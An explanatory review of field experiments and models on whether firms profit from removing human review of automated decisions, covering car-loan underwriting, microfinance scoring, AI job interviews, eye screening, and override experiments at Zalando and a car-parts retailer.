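# Do firms gain from automating decisions without human review? The evidence

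## What removing human review means, and when it should pay

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions an employee would otherwise make, such as whether to approve a loan, what price to quote or which driver gets a trip. Firms have done this with fixed rules for decades. They now also use machine-learning models and, increasingly, AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps and have some freedom to choose the steps. Whatever the technology, the firm has to decide what its staff do with the output. Under human review, a person checks the machine's decision and can change or stop it before or soon after it takes effect. Under full automation, the decision takes effect without a person checking that individual case.

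Removing human review saves the reviewer's wages and speeds up decisions, but it also lets through mistakes the reviewer would have caught. Some of these mistakes lead to refunds or lawsuits, and a rare one costs more than years of saved wages. The firm's return is the value of the saved wages and faster decisions minus the cost of these mistakes.

### Forms of review

The strictest form of review is an approval gate, a point in a process that work cannot pass until a person signs off. Singapore's government recommends such gates for AI agents. Its framework, described in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), asks organisations to define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must approve or step in.

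In a looser arrangement, the machine acts while a person watches and can override it, meaning replace its decision with their own. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, 2020 guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), calls this "human-over-the-loop" and gives the example of a driver who adjusts a satellite navigation system mid-journey. It calls full automation "human-out-of-the-loop".

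Firms can also check a sample of decisions afterwards. Suppose a supervisor looks at one refund decision in fifty. If the check comes early enough to reverse the refund, only that decision had human review. If it comes too late, it changes nothing for that customer, but the firm still learns how often its system makes mistakes.

Having a person somewhere in the process does not guarantee meaningful review. The UK data-protection regulator's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), treats a decision as solely automated when it has "no meaningful human involvement". If an employee clicks "approve" on everything, the firm pays for review even though its decisions are still fully automated.

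### Three comparisons

Studies of automation make different comparisons, and people often cite the result of one as though it settled another. Some studies compare how well a machine and a human do the same task. Others compare the machine alone with the machine plus a human reviewer. Still others compare reviewing every decision with selective review, in which people check only some decisions, usually the riskiest or least certain.

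The most direct evidence on whether a firm should drop review comes from comparisons that vary the amount of review. Comparing machine and human performance is of little help, because a machine that beats people on average can still make errors that a person would spot, and one that does worse on average may make no errors on half the cases.

One experiment compares automating every decision, having people decide every case with AI help, and automating only the cases where the AI is fairly sure. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid online participants to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model when the experiment ran in 2024. People without AI help got 68.9% right, and the model alone would have got 73.3%. When people decided every case after seeing the model's estimate of the probability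 that the statement was true, accuracy was 72.3%, one point lower than the model alone. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the model decided the cases where its estimate was below 33% or above 69% and people decided the rest, again with the estimate shown. Average human time per statement, counting the automated ones as zero, fell from about 45 seconds to about 20.

A manager who saw only the first pair of figures might have dismissed the fact-checkers and lost the 1.6 points they add on uncertain cases. Participants put too much weight on their own information, which lowered their accuracy when the model was confident and usually right. When the model gave fifty-fifty odds, they were right 62% of the time. The participants were lay people judging encyclopedia facts, and the experiment measured accuracy rather than financial gain.

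### The value of reviewing one decision

To get to money, a firm has to price each thing that a reviewer does. The expected value of reviewing one decision, compared with letting it take effect unchecked, is

**p·q·L − (1 − p)·f·G − c − d**

When the result is negative, removing review pays.

| Term | Meaning | Example (invented) | Evidence that informs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | The machine's error rate | 2% | Tests of AI work against a human standard; audits of samples |
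| q | Share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects | 50% | Experiments with known errors among the cases |
| L | Average loss from one error | $400 | Repair and refund costs, reported failures, court records |
| f | Share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns | 1% | Experiments that allow or block overrides |
| G | Cost of one wrongly overturned decision | $100 | Outcomes of overridden cases |
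| c | Cost of the reviewer's time | $2.50 | Trials that time staff with and without review |
| d | Cost of the delay | $0.20 | Deployment records; sales or customers lost while waiting |

In this made-up example, a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer corrects 100 of those errors, which saves $40,000, but also overturns 98 of the 9,800 correct decisions, which costs $9,800. The reviewer's time costs another $25,000, and delay costs $2,000. The net gain from review is $3,200, or $0.32 per decision.

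The number of wrong decisions in this example barely changes, from 200 to 198. Review pays only because a machine error costs four times as much as a reviewer's error, so counting only mistakes would make the reviewer look useless.

The margin is also thin. With the other values fixed, the reviewer has to correct at least 46% of the errors for the firm to break even. At q = 14%, the reviewer corrects 28 errors instead of 100, and the gain of $0.32 per decision becomes a loss of $2.56. Reviewers may not notice when they are doing badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects. If the machine improves enough that p falls below about 1.84%, reviewing everything loses money even with the original reviewer.

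In 1986 the American quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a simpler version of this calculation for deciding whether factories should inspect all incoming parts or none, which Baudin (2017) describes. Inspection pays when the share of bad parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a bad one through. This is the formula above with a perfect inspector and no delay. In the invented example, it would put the tipping point at about 0.6%, a third of the true figure, so a firm that assumes its reviewers are perfect will keep them even when error rates are too low to justify their cost.

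Lonkar (2026) gives a closer result in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar proves that review lowers expected loss exactly when the machine's error rate, p, exceeds r + c/L, where r is the chance that the result is still wrong after review. If a reviewer corrects a share q of errors and spoils a share f of correct decisions, then r = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)f. Substituting this r gives the formula above when both kinds of error cost the same and delay costs nothing. Lonkar also asks firms to log the cases that a reviewer passes to somebody else, which add to c and d without being settled by that reviewer.

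In simulations, the benefit of human review also depends mostly on the loss per error and the reviewer's skill. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) tested a system that sends doubtful cases to a person. When each missed case counted as a loss of 5 units, the system's total loss was slightly higher than that of full automation. It was 19% lower at 10 units per missed case and 78% lower at 100 units. Accuracy without review was 92.7%. A simulated reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%, and one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%.

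A good reviewer often has private information, which is relevant information missing from the machine's data. For example, a shop manager may know that the road outside closes next week when the pricing software has no data on the closure. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works through the theory. A reviewer who combined both sources of information perfectly would always improve accuracy, however good the machine. Real people tend to count the same evidence twice when they and the machine have both seen it, so above a certain level of ability the machine does better without them. That level is lower when the two sets of information overlap more. Even a perfect reviewer's improvement in accuracy has to be worth c and d.

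Two firms in the PDPC's framework reasoned in much the same way, though without a formula. Grab, a Singapore ride-hailing company, allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute without human review. Spending ten seconds on each trip would require more than 800 reviewers at any moment and keep customers waiting, while a poor allocation does little harm. Suade Labs, which sells software that prepares banks' regulatory reports, kept a person in the process because reading the rules takes expertise and a wrong report is expensive for the client.

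### Reviewing only some decisions

Deming's rule is to inspect every part or none. *Inspecting Supplier Material*, from SPC for Excel, explains that the rule assumes a single kind of part. If every part is equally likely to be defective, there is no reason to inspect one rather than another. But many automated systems give each decision a confidence score. If the score is reliable, errors are concentrated among the low-scoring decisions, and the firm can assign its reviewers to those.

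Suppose the riskiest tenth of decisions in the invented example contains 60% of the errors, and q is again 50%. Of 10,000 decisions, people now review only the riskiest 1,000, of which 120 are wrong. They correct 60, which saves $24,000, but wrongly change about nine correct ones, which costs $880. Time and delay cost another $2,700. The net gain is $20,420, or about $2.04 per decision across all 10,000, more than six times the gain from reviewing everything. Reviewing everything gains less because reviewing the other 9,000 decisions loses about $1.91 each.

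A concentration of 60% in a tenth of cases is at least possible. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) tested a small model trained to copy another system's choices in a video game. The model matched that system in 96.1% of all situations, and in 98.4% of the roughly nine-tenths where it was most confident. The remaining 9.2% of situations therefore held about 63% of the disagreements. A game is a tidy environment, so a firm would have to measure the concentration in its own cases.

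The idea of choosing which cases to automate owes much to *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), which studied photographs of the eye used to detect damage from diabetes. Individual doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%. Giving the algorithm some images and doctors the rest brought the rate down to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from differences in the algorithm's accuracy between images, since it made no errors on roughly 40% of them. The rest came from using the doctors' freed time on the hard images, where several doctors could look instead of one. Businesses often divide cases using two cut-offs. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes software for matching duplicate customer records that accepts the clear matches, rejects the clear non-matches and leaves the middle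 to a person.

How much a firm saves depends on how well the score picks out errors, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

The gains may be smaller than calculated, because the calculation assumes that reviewers behave the same when they see only the difficult cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested something close to that assumption on 259 clinicians by hiding AI predictions likely to be wrong. This undid part of the harm from bad predictions, but the clinicians missed more conditions. Reviewers may also lose skill. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on software engineering, warns that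 people left with only rare and difficult cases lose the routine practice they need to handle them.

Selective review also adds less as machines improve. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, using the behaviour of their original participants. Full automation would get 86.4% of statements right, people deciding every case with the AI's help would get 83.0%, and the best selective arrangement would get 86.7%. The share of cases going to people would drop from 45.5% to 13.9%. Paying people to review about one case in seven for a gain of 0.3 percentage points in accuracy is worthwhile only if errors are expensive.

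### Where the numbers come from

Most evidence on these terms comes from one of two designs. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign which customers, cases or workers get review. Apart from review, the groups differ only by chance, so a difference in outcomes too large to be chance is the effect of review. In an observational study, researchers record arrangements that people chose. Firms tend to drop review where the machine already works well, so a low error rate among unreviewed decisions may only mean that those decisions were easy. Usage data have the same weakness. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of a coding agent approve fewer steps individually, but their preference is little evidence of how much they gain from it.

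Randomised trials are best at measuring c. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a live customer-support system, one that needed an operator to confirm the final step and one that could finish without confirmation, with about 17,000 customers in each group. Removing the confirmation requirement cut operator time per customer from 187.66 to 150.13 seconds, with no statistically significant change in how correctly cases were resolved. (Those averages imply a 20% fall, though the paper gives 25%.) At a labour cost of $24 an hour, the saving is about 25 cents per customer, a tenth of the invented value of c above. The firm kept operator approval on higher-risk steps, so the result does not apply to those steps.

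The natural measure of p is the acceptance rate, the share of AI-produced work that a qualified human judge would accept as finished. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) bases its rules for releasing AI answers on this kind of judgment, with experts holding the AI to the standard they apply to their own work. Showing that an error rate is small takes many checks, even when none of them finds an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) advises dividing 3 by the tolerable error rate to get the rough number of error-free checks needed before anyone claims that work needs no review. By that rule, 140 error-free documents show only that the error rate is probably below about 2.1%, which is not low enough to justify dropping review in the invented example. Lonkar's exact version of the calculation requires 2,995 error-free cases to show a rate below one in a thousand, and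 more if the cases resemble one another.

The loss per error, L, is the hardest to estimate. L is an average, so it can depend mostly on large losses that are too rare for most firms or studies to encounter. Trials that last a week or a month will usually miss them. Reported disasters and court records do include such losses, but usually without a count of the decisions that went right, so they show how large a loss can be but provide almost no evidence of how often one occurs.

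## Randomised trials in which a machine took over the whole task

In 2013 a large American car-loan company began randomly assigning each new application either to software or to an underwriter, the employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The comparison used the company's records of what each loan had cost and how much had been repaid so far, so it comes closer to measuring the firm's return than a test of accuracy or speed would.

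### The car-loan experiment

Jansen and colleagues report that about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships entered the draw, and about 140,000 became loans. In this market, a dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders, and those that want the loan bid for it. The company's underwriters followed a guideline that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The machine used a regression equation, which is simple software by today's standards, to estimate the risk of default from the borrower's details.

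Profit here means the present value of what a loan brings in, minus the money the lender put into it, as a percentage of that money. It was 26.4% on the underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points higher on the machine's. The default rate was about 23.5% for the underwriters and 1.6 points lower for the machine. The machine also charged 0.44 points more interest, on loans with an average rate of about 19%. Defaults fell even though higher rates often go with riskier borrowers.

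Most of the loans were due to run beyond the end of the data, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate the final profit on those still open. The result does not depend on these estimates, since the gap was 2.5 points among the roughly 18,900 loans whose full original term had passed. The machine also does not seem to have raised its margin by making fewer loans, since it received half of the applications and made about half of the loans.

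This measure of profit leaves out staff pay. Indarte (2021), in discussion slides that share the paper's title, *Rise of the Machines*, puts the underwriters' average commission at $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment tied to how their loans performed. On a $15,000 loan, 2.7 points of profit is about $400, so the lender gained about ten times as much from better loans as it could have saved in commission.

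### Why the gap was widest on difficult loans

The machine's advantage was largest with the riskiest borrowers. The online appendix by Jansen and colleagues breaks down the extra profit on its loans, in percentage points, by the borrower's credit score and by debt relative to income:

| | Low credit score | Medium credit score | High credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High debt** | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
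| **Medium debt** | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| **Low debt** | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

The abstract of *Rise of the Machines* describes people and the machine as performing similarly on low-risk, less complex loans, but the machine was ahead in all nine of these groups.

Jansen and colleagues scored each loan for complexity, using more than 15 years of the company's earlier loans to work out which kinds had outcomes that were hard to predict. As complexity rose, the underwriters' results got worse and the machine's stayed fairly steady. One might have expected the opposite, because an underwriter can look beyond the numbers when a borrower has little credit history, and this kind of private information ought to help most in hard cases. Jansen and colleagues take the result as a sign that people struggle to weigh many risk factors at once.

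The study also found a problem with incentives. Underwriters earned commission on each contract, so they wanted to win bids. When a high-risk borrower asked for more than 125% of the car's value, the company required an exception and a higher interest rate, which made the bid less competitive. Just under 125%, an underwriter could offer a better rate on almost the same risk. The underwriters' loans bunched just below 125%, and those borrowers had more debt, lower credit scores and more past bankruptcies than the pattern elsewhere would predict. On these loans, the machine's default rate after three years was 8 points lower than the underwriters', and its profit advantage widened to 7.5 points.

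Indarte questions whether these are two separate explanations. Complex loans may also be the easiest to manipulate, in which case the underwriters' poor results on them are further evidence of bad incentives and little evidence about human ability. Indarte suggested checking whether the bunching was worse among complex loans. If commission is the main problem, a firm might recover much of the gain by paying staff differently, without any automation. Finer risk tiers might help too, since a borrower who only just qualified for a tier got the same rate as the safest borrower in it.

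Indarte also wanted more evidence that applications were assigned at random. The data cover only applications that became loans, so outsiders cannot check whether the people and the machine started with similar applicants. The gains may not carry over to small-business lending, which relies more on information that is hard to put into numbers. Car buyers have a strong reason to keep paying, because many need the car to get to work, and a machine might do worse in markets where more borrowers choose to default. If every lender adopted similar software, competition could erode the extra profit.

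### Would a reviewer have added anything?

The experiment compared a machine working alone with people working alone. The company did not test a group in which underwriters checked the machine's decisions, so the trial cannot show that full automation beats a machine with a reviewer. An early draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), reports that the lender still verified borrowers' details before paying the dealer.

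On a $15,000 loan, such a reviewer would have needed to raise profit by only about 0.3 percentage points to cover the $41 cost of the review. But a reviewer on commission might have lowered profit by overriding the machine's prices to win more bids.

Other lending experiments suggest that people and machines can do well together. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar ran a randomised trial at a bank whose credit committees received a computer-generated score for small-business applicants. Lending was more profitable when committees had the score than when they didn't, although people still made the decisions. Jansen and colleagues cite a field experiment in which lenders' discretion slightly improved on a machine's recommendations.

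The customer-support trial by Borovkov and colleagues is closer to the comparison a firm needs, because both groups of customers dealt with the same AI system and the only difference was whether an operator gave final confirmation.

### An African bank's partly automated lending

*Credit Scoring vs. Expert Judgment* (Gietzen, 2017) reports a trial at an African bank that lends to very small businesses, with an average loan of about $600. From May to August 2015, the bank gave half of its 28 branches, chosen at random, a credit-scoring system that relied on the applicant's credit bureau record. In the other branches, a loan officer visited each applicant's business, worked out its income and debts, and took the case to a committee.

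The new process was a form of selective review, although Gietzen describes it as automated. The system recommended accepting about 65% of applications and rejecting about 15%, and it sent the remaining 20% through the old procedure. Staff could also override it with management's approval, and the branches approved 1,096 of the 1,735 applications that it marked for rejection. Many of these overrides corrected errors, such as a repaid loan that the records still showed as outstanding. Others happened because staff distrusted the computer or because the officers' pay depended partly on how much they lent.

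The scoring branches rejected 6 percentage points more applications than the others. The share of borrowers who were ever more than 30 days late with a payment did not differ significantly. Gietzen concludes that the system raised the bank's profit by making screening cheaper.

This conclusion is less certain than it looks. Gietzen assumed, rather than measured, that scoring cut operating costs by 10%, and took the level of those costs from industry figures. In practice, officers often spent as long as before on applications that the system had told them to accept. The finding on late payment is also imprecise, because the trial had only 28 branches. The share of borrowers who paid late was an estimated 3.2 percentage points higher in the scoring branches, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Gietzen's assumptions imply a gain of around $11 on a $600 loan, which extra credit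 losses of 2% of the loan would cancel.

Even on these assumptions, the old procedure did better for the largest loans, where turning away a good borrower costs the bank more. Fewer than 5% of applications were for more than $3,000, so this made little difference to the total.

### What happened when the economy changed

The car-loan experiment took place in a stable economy. A system built on past loans may do worse when those loans stop being a good guide to new ones. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) looked for this effect in American car loans made between 2018 and 2022, before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

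Khoei studies two lenders, Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services, where the share of automated decisions jumps at certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. The study was not randomised, but borrowers just above and just below such a score are much alike, so any difference in their default rates is probably due to how the lender made the decision.

Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions did not differ significantly. Khoei estimates that afterwards automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely to default within three years.

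The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Scoring just above one of the cut-offs raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 8.5 points, so the method scales up a small difference between borrowers just above and just below the cut-off. The 14.3-point effect is also more than five times the sample's average three-year default rate of 2.7%.

Differences between the borrowers may explain why Khoei's comparison found no gap before the pandemic while Jansen and colleagues found one in their car-loan experiment. Khoei's borrowers had an average credit score of 722 and paid about 3.3% interest. Those in the car-loan experiment paid 19%, and the machine's gains were largest on the weakest borrowers.

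After the pandemic began, human underwriters made smaller and shorter loans than the automated systems did. Khoei thinks the underwriters expected layoffs in some industries and realised that government relief had inflated credit scores. The data do not show their reasoning. The gap in defaults later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with newer data.

Khoei also compares lenders that automate nearly everything, such as Capital One and Ford Credit, with lenders that use both automated and human decisions, such as Toyota and Ally. This comes close to comparing full automation with selective review. After the pandemic began, the three-year default rate at the highly automated lenders rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the mixed ones. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value.

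Lenders choose how much to automate, so other differences between them could explain part of the difference in defaults. The extra defaults also may not have reduced profit much, because the fully automated lenders raised their interest rates by about 0.4 points relative to the mixed lenders. If a borrower owes $20,000 and the lender loses half of that in a default, an extra 2.6 points of defaults costs an average of $260 per loan, while the extra interest brings in about $240 over three years. On these rough numbers, the fully automated lenders lost very little by having no reviewers, even in a crisis, because their customers covered most of the loss through higher interest.

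The mixed lenders shifted only 2.6% of their loans from automated to human decisions. Khoei attributes this to underwriters already being busy and new ones taking a long time to train. A firm that plans to bring back human review in an emergency would face the same problem, and would have no experienced staff to start with.

### Job interviews by an AI agent

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel tested AI agents that interview job applicants by voice. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The direct comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660 of those applications, according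 to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of such systems.

The AI conducted the interview by itself, but in every group human recruiters assessed the interview along with a standardised test and decided whom to hire. The trial therefore compared two ways of gathering information for recruiters, and it provides little evidence about removing human review.

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. Professional recruiters had not predicted this. The last two increases are measured across all applicants and are nearly equal, so the firm gained more recruits, and they were about as likely to stay for a month as other recruits. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that they were no less productive.

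The researchers attribute the result to consistency. When a firm spreads interviews across many recruiters, each asks slightly different things, so some of the apparent difference between applicants comes from who interviewed them. The AI interviewed applicants more uniformly, while still responding to what they said, and drew out more information relevant to hiring.

The effect on the firm's costs is less clear. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, and that technical glitches disrupted roughly 7% of those interviews. The firm saved interviewers' time but needed more time for review, so whether it saved labour overall depends on how long each task takes.

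### Eye screening without a specialist

In one medical trial, the machine made the final decision, but only for some patients. Diabetes can damage the back of the eye, and an AI system made by Digital Diagnostics detects this damage from photographs without a doctor. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of the system at a hospital in Bangladesh. The researchers randomised whole clinic days, 51 with the AI and 54 without, and 993 patients with diabetes took part.

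All of these patients had the AI exam. On control days, they all then saw a specialist, whatever the result. On the other days, patients the AI cleared went home with advice to have a general eye exam in three months, while those with signs of disease or poor-quality photographs still saw a specialist.

On AI days, the clinic completed 1.59 visits per specialist hour among patients with diabetes, 40% more than the 1.14 on control days. Among all the clinic's patients, the rise was about 20%. The specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes per hour in both groups, even though their cases were more complicated on AI days. The difference comes from the 331 patients whom the AI cleared on its own.

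Measured against the judgment of human graders who also examined the photographs, the AI caught 93.9% of the patients with disease and correctly cleared 84.0% of those without it. By these figures, roughly 2% of the patients it cleared had disease. The trial did not follow these patients to learn the consequences, and the three-month check would have limited the harm. The AI's false alarms only took up some of a specialist's time, because a person examined everyone it flagged.

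The hospital had far more patients than it could see, so other patients immediately filled the time the AI freed. A clinic with empty appointments would gain nothing from that time unless it cut its specialists' hours. The trial also involved only three specialists, and at least one author is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics.

A smaller American trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, compared the same kind of exam with a referral. 81 young people with diabetes had an AI exam on the spot at their diabetes clinic, and 83 were referred to an eye-care provider and given information about why it mattered. Everyone in the first group completed an exam within six months, compared with only 22% of the second group. The AI did not have to be better than an eye doctor to produce this result, because most of the second group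 did not see one within that time.

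## Field experiments that allowed or blocked human overrides

A few companies have run the same automated system for two groups and varied only whether staff could override it. The difference in profit between the groups is the value of the overrides. Overrides lowered profit at a car-parts retailer. At an online fashion retailer, they made no clear difference on average because good and bad overrides offset each other.

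### Zalando's discounts

Zalando sells clothes and shoes online across Europe. Each week an algorithm forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels, then picks a discount between 0% and 70%. Category managers, each responsible for a part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace that discount with a deeper one. Pricing managers then approve the changes in batches that can include thousands of products, checking only the overall level of discount. These overrides covered about 7% of daily prices, and the affected products brought in about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

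*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando blocked overrides on randomly chosen groups of products. In the pilot, the category managers did not know about the experiment and proposed discounts as usual.

The pilot ran for 15 days in 12 countries. To limit the risk, Zalando included only the half of overrides that looked worst in advance, based on the expected profit margin at the manager's price compared with that at the algorithm's price. This left 124,923 product-country pairs, covering 32,897 products.

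The full-range experiment ran for 13 days in eight countries and covered about 650,000 products, or five million product-country pairs. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group. The table shows the effect of blocking on the products that managers had tried to discount.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot:** the half ranked worst | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
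| **Full range:** all overrides | +14% | −39% | −38% | −12.7% (not significant) |
| **Full range:** the half ranked worse | +14% | −27% | −21% | +10.5% (not significant) |
| **Full range:** the half ranked better | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32.1% |

Taken together, the overrides were more likely to be raising profit than lowering it, though the result is often summarised as "no effect on profit". The margin of error for the effect of blocking them runs from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 4%. Across all five million pairs, most of which had no override to block, profit was 3.6% lower with blocking, which is also within the margin of error.

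### Why some of the discounts paid and others did not

A category manager sets the same discount for a product in every country where Zalando sells it. If a coat is selling badly in Spain and well in Sweden, the manager's discount needlessly reduces revenue in Sweden. The algorithm sets a separate discount for each country, and prices varied more between countries when Zalando blocked the overrides. Interviews also showed that some managers overrode the algorithm out of distrust, partly because they could not see how it worked.

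Category managers, however, follow fashion closely. They can notice that a style is going out of favour before the sales figures show it, and discount it before the warehouse fills up with unwanted stock. This private information is hard to turn into data the algorithm can use.

Zalando limits how far the algorithm can move a price in one week and how deep a discount it can set, because its forecasts are unreliable for prices far from the current one. Managers can go past those limits. Huelden and colleagues believe that the most profitable overrides are those where the forecast also favours a price outside the limits. The manager's judgment then also adds value as a second opinion, which makes it safer to act on a forecast that the company would not trust by itself.

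### Why the 237% does not carry over

The pilot's profit figure is easy to quote but probably not very useful. Zalando picked the overrides behind it because they looked bad, so the figure can't be applied to overrides in general. Even for bad overrides, the percentage depends heavily on how thin the margins were to begin with.

Suppose a pair of shoes costs the shop €50 and a manager discounts it to €52. The shop sells 100 pairs and makes a profit of €200. Blocking the discount raises the price by 30%, to €67.60, and cuts sales by 65%, to 35 pairs. Profit more than triples, to €616. If the shoes had cost the shop €40, the same changes in price and sales would have lowered profit from €1,200 to €966.

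The way the percentage was calculated adds to the problem. Huelden and colleagues divide the change in profit by the absolute value of the profit the products would have made with the overrides in place. When they split the pilot in two by predicted quality, one half would have made a profit and the other a loss, and these partly cancel in the total used as the divisor for the whole pilot. The better-ranked half gained 477% and the worse-ranked half 144%, even though the better-ranked half gained 58% less money.

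The full-range experiment offers a direct check, because its worse-ranked half contains roughly the kind of override that the pilot blocked. The gain in that half was 10.5%, and the margin of error reaches only to about 30%. The countries and dates differed, but blocking bad overrides in the full-range experiment produced a gain far below 237%.

The sums are modest relative to Zalando's total profit. Products with overrides earned about 7% of it. If the better and worse halves of the overrides each accounted for about half of that share, blocking only the worse half would add less than 0.5% to total profit, and blocking only the better half would reduce it by a little over 1%.

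Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers often cut prices to clear stock, and clothes left unsold because a discount was blocked may have to be sold for much less at the end of the season. The overrides might therefore have performed better in a longer trial.

### Car parts: overrides that helped only with new products

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report a year-long trial with an American retailer of replacement car parts. They find that overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, although overrides on growth-stage products (those new to the market) increased it.

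The retailer had built a tool that flags slow-selling parts for removal from particular stores. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the tool forecasts demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, weather and sales history. The company's buyers, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of the tool's choices and kept those parts on the shelves. To test whether the buyers had useful knowledge or were just stubborn, the retailer followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in other, randomly selected stores. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

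The buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for growth-stage products but lowered it for mature and declining ones. The great majority of car parts are mature or declining, so the overall effect was negative.

A new part has no sales history, so the tool has little data on it, but buyers can learn about it from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets repairs from a dealer, and the dealer buys parts from manufacturers such as Bosch. The manufacturers therefore see which parts are failing long before an independent retailer does. In interviews, buyers said they regularly heard such news from suppliers, often informally.

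Stock in this business turns over only about once a year, so a shorter trial would have caught few of the sales buyers hoped for. The trial's length makes its average more trustworthy than Zalando's. The trial also gives the firm a rule that needs no forecasting, because a retailer knows how long a part has been on the market. The firm could accept overrides on new parts and ignore them on old ones.

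### Suppliers who could adjust a credit score

Many suppliers lend to their business customers by letting them pay weeks after delivery. *Machine + Man*, by Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), reports an experiment with 428 such suppliers. All used Credit2B, a service that scores business customers with a neural network and recommends how much credit to give each one. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half got an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended credit limit, with instructions to use it for their "expertise and private information".

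The slider quickly changed suppliers' behaviour. The gap between the credit they gave and the credit the model recommended grew by 18% more in the slider group than in the control group. Total lending did not change, so suppliers in the slider group were moving credit between customers, with many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases.

Over the next two months, the share of credit that slipped into late payment fell by 13% more for suppliers with the slider. The improvement came from private customers with no social media accounts. Human adjustments had no detectable benefit for public companies, or for private ones with a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn page. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the available information about the more visible firms. Suppliers' notes on customers give some idea of the information it lacked. One records a customer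 promising to pay eventually, out of gratitude for generous initial terms.

Where several suppliers were competing for the same customer, the slider made late payment worse. But orders rose by 68% more in the slider group, and a supplier may sensibly accept some late payment in return for more sales. The Credit2B score only predicts whether a customer will pay on time, so a firm that follows it strictly could lose good business. However, the study did not measure profit, its order figures come partly from customers' own projections, and a 68% difference is large for a change to a screen.

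The control group's decisions were also not fully automated. Suppliers' lending differed from the recommendation by an average of 62%. Even without the slider, some suppliers could depart from it within limits or with a senior manager's approval, while others had to follow it strictly. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less. Its results cover only two months, and a customer heading for bankruptcy may still be paying during that time. Costello also sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

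### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring*, by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), covers 15 firms that hire for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had adopted an online test that rates each applicant green, yellow or red, and they let their hiring managers decide how much weight to give it. The study is often cited alongside the experiments in this section, but it did not randomly vary whether managers could override the test.

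The main outcome is how long new workers stay, which matters to these firms because the median worker leaves after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%, so the ratings contained useful information.

The researchers then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. They compared 445 managers, adjusting for location and the mix of applicants. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time.

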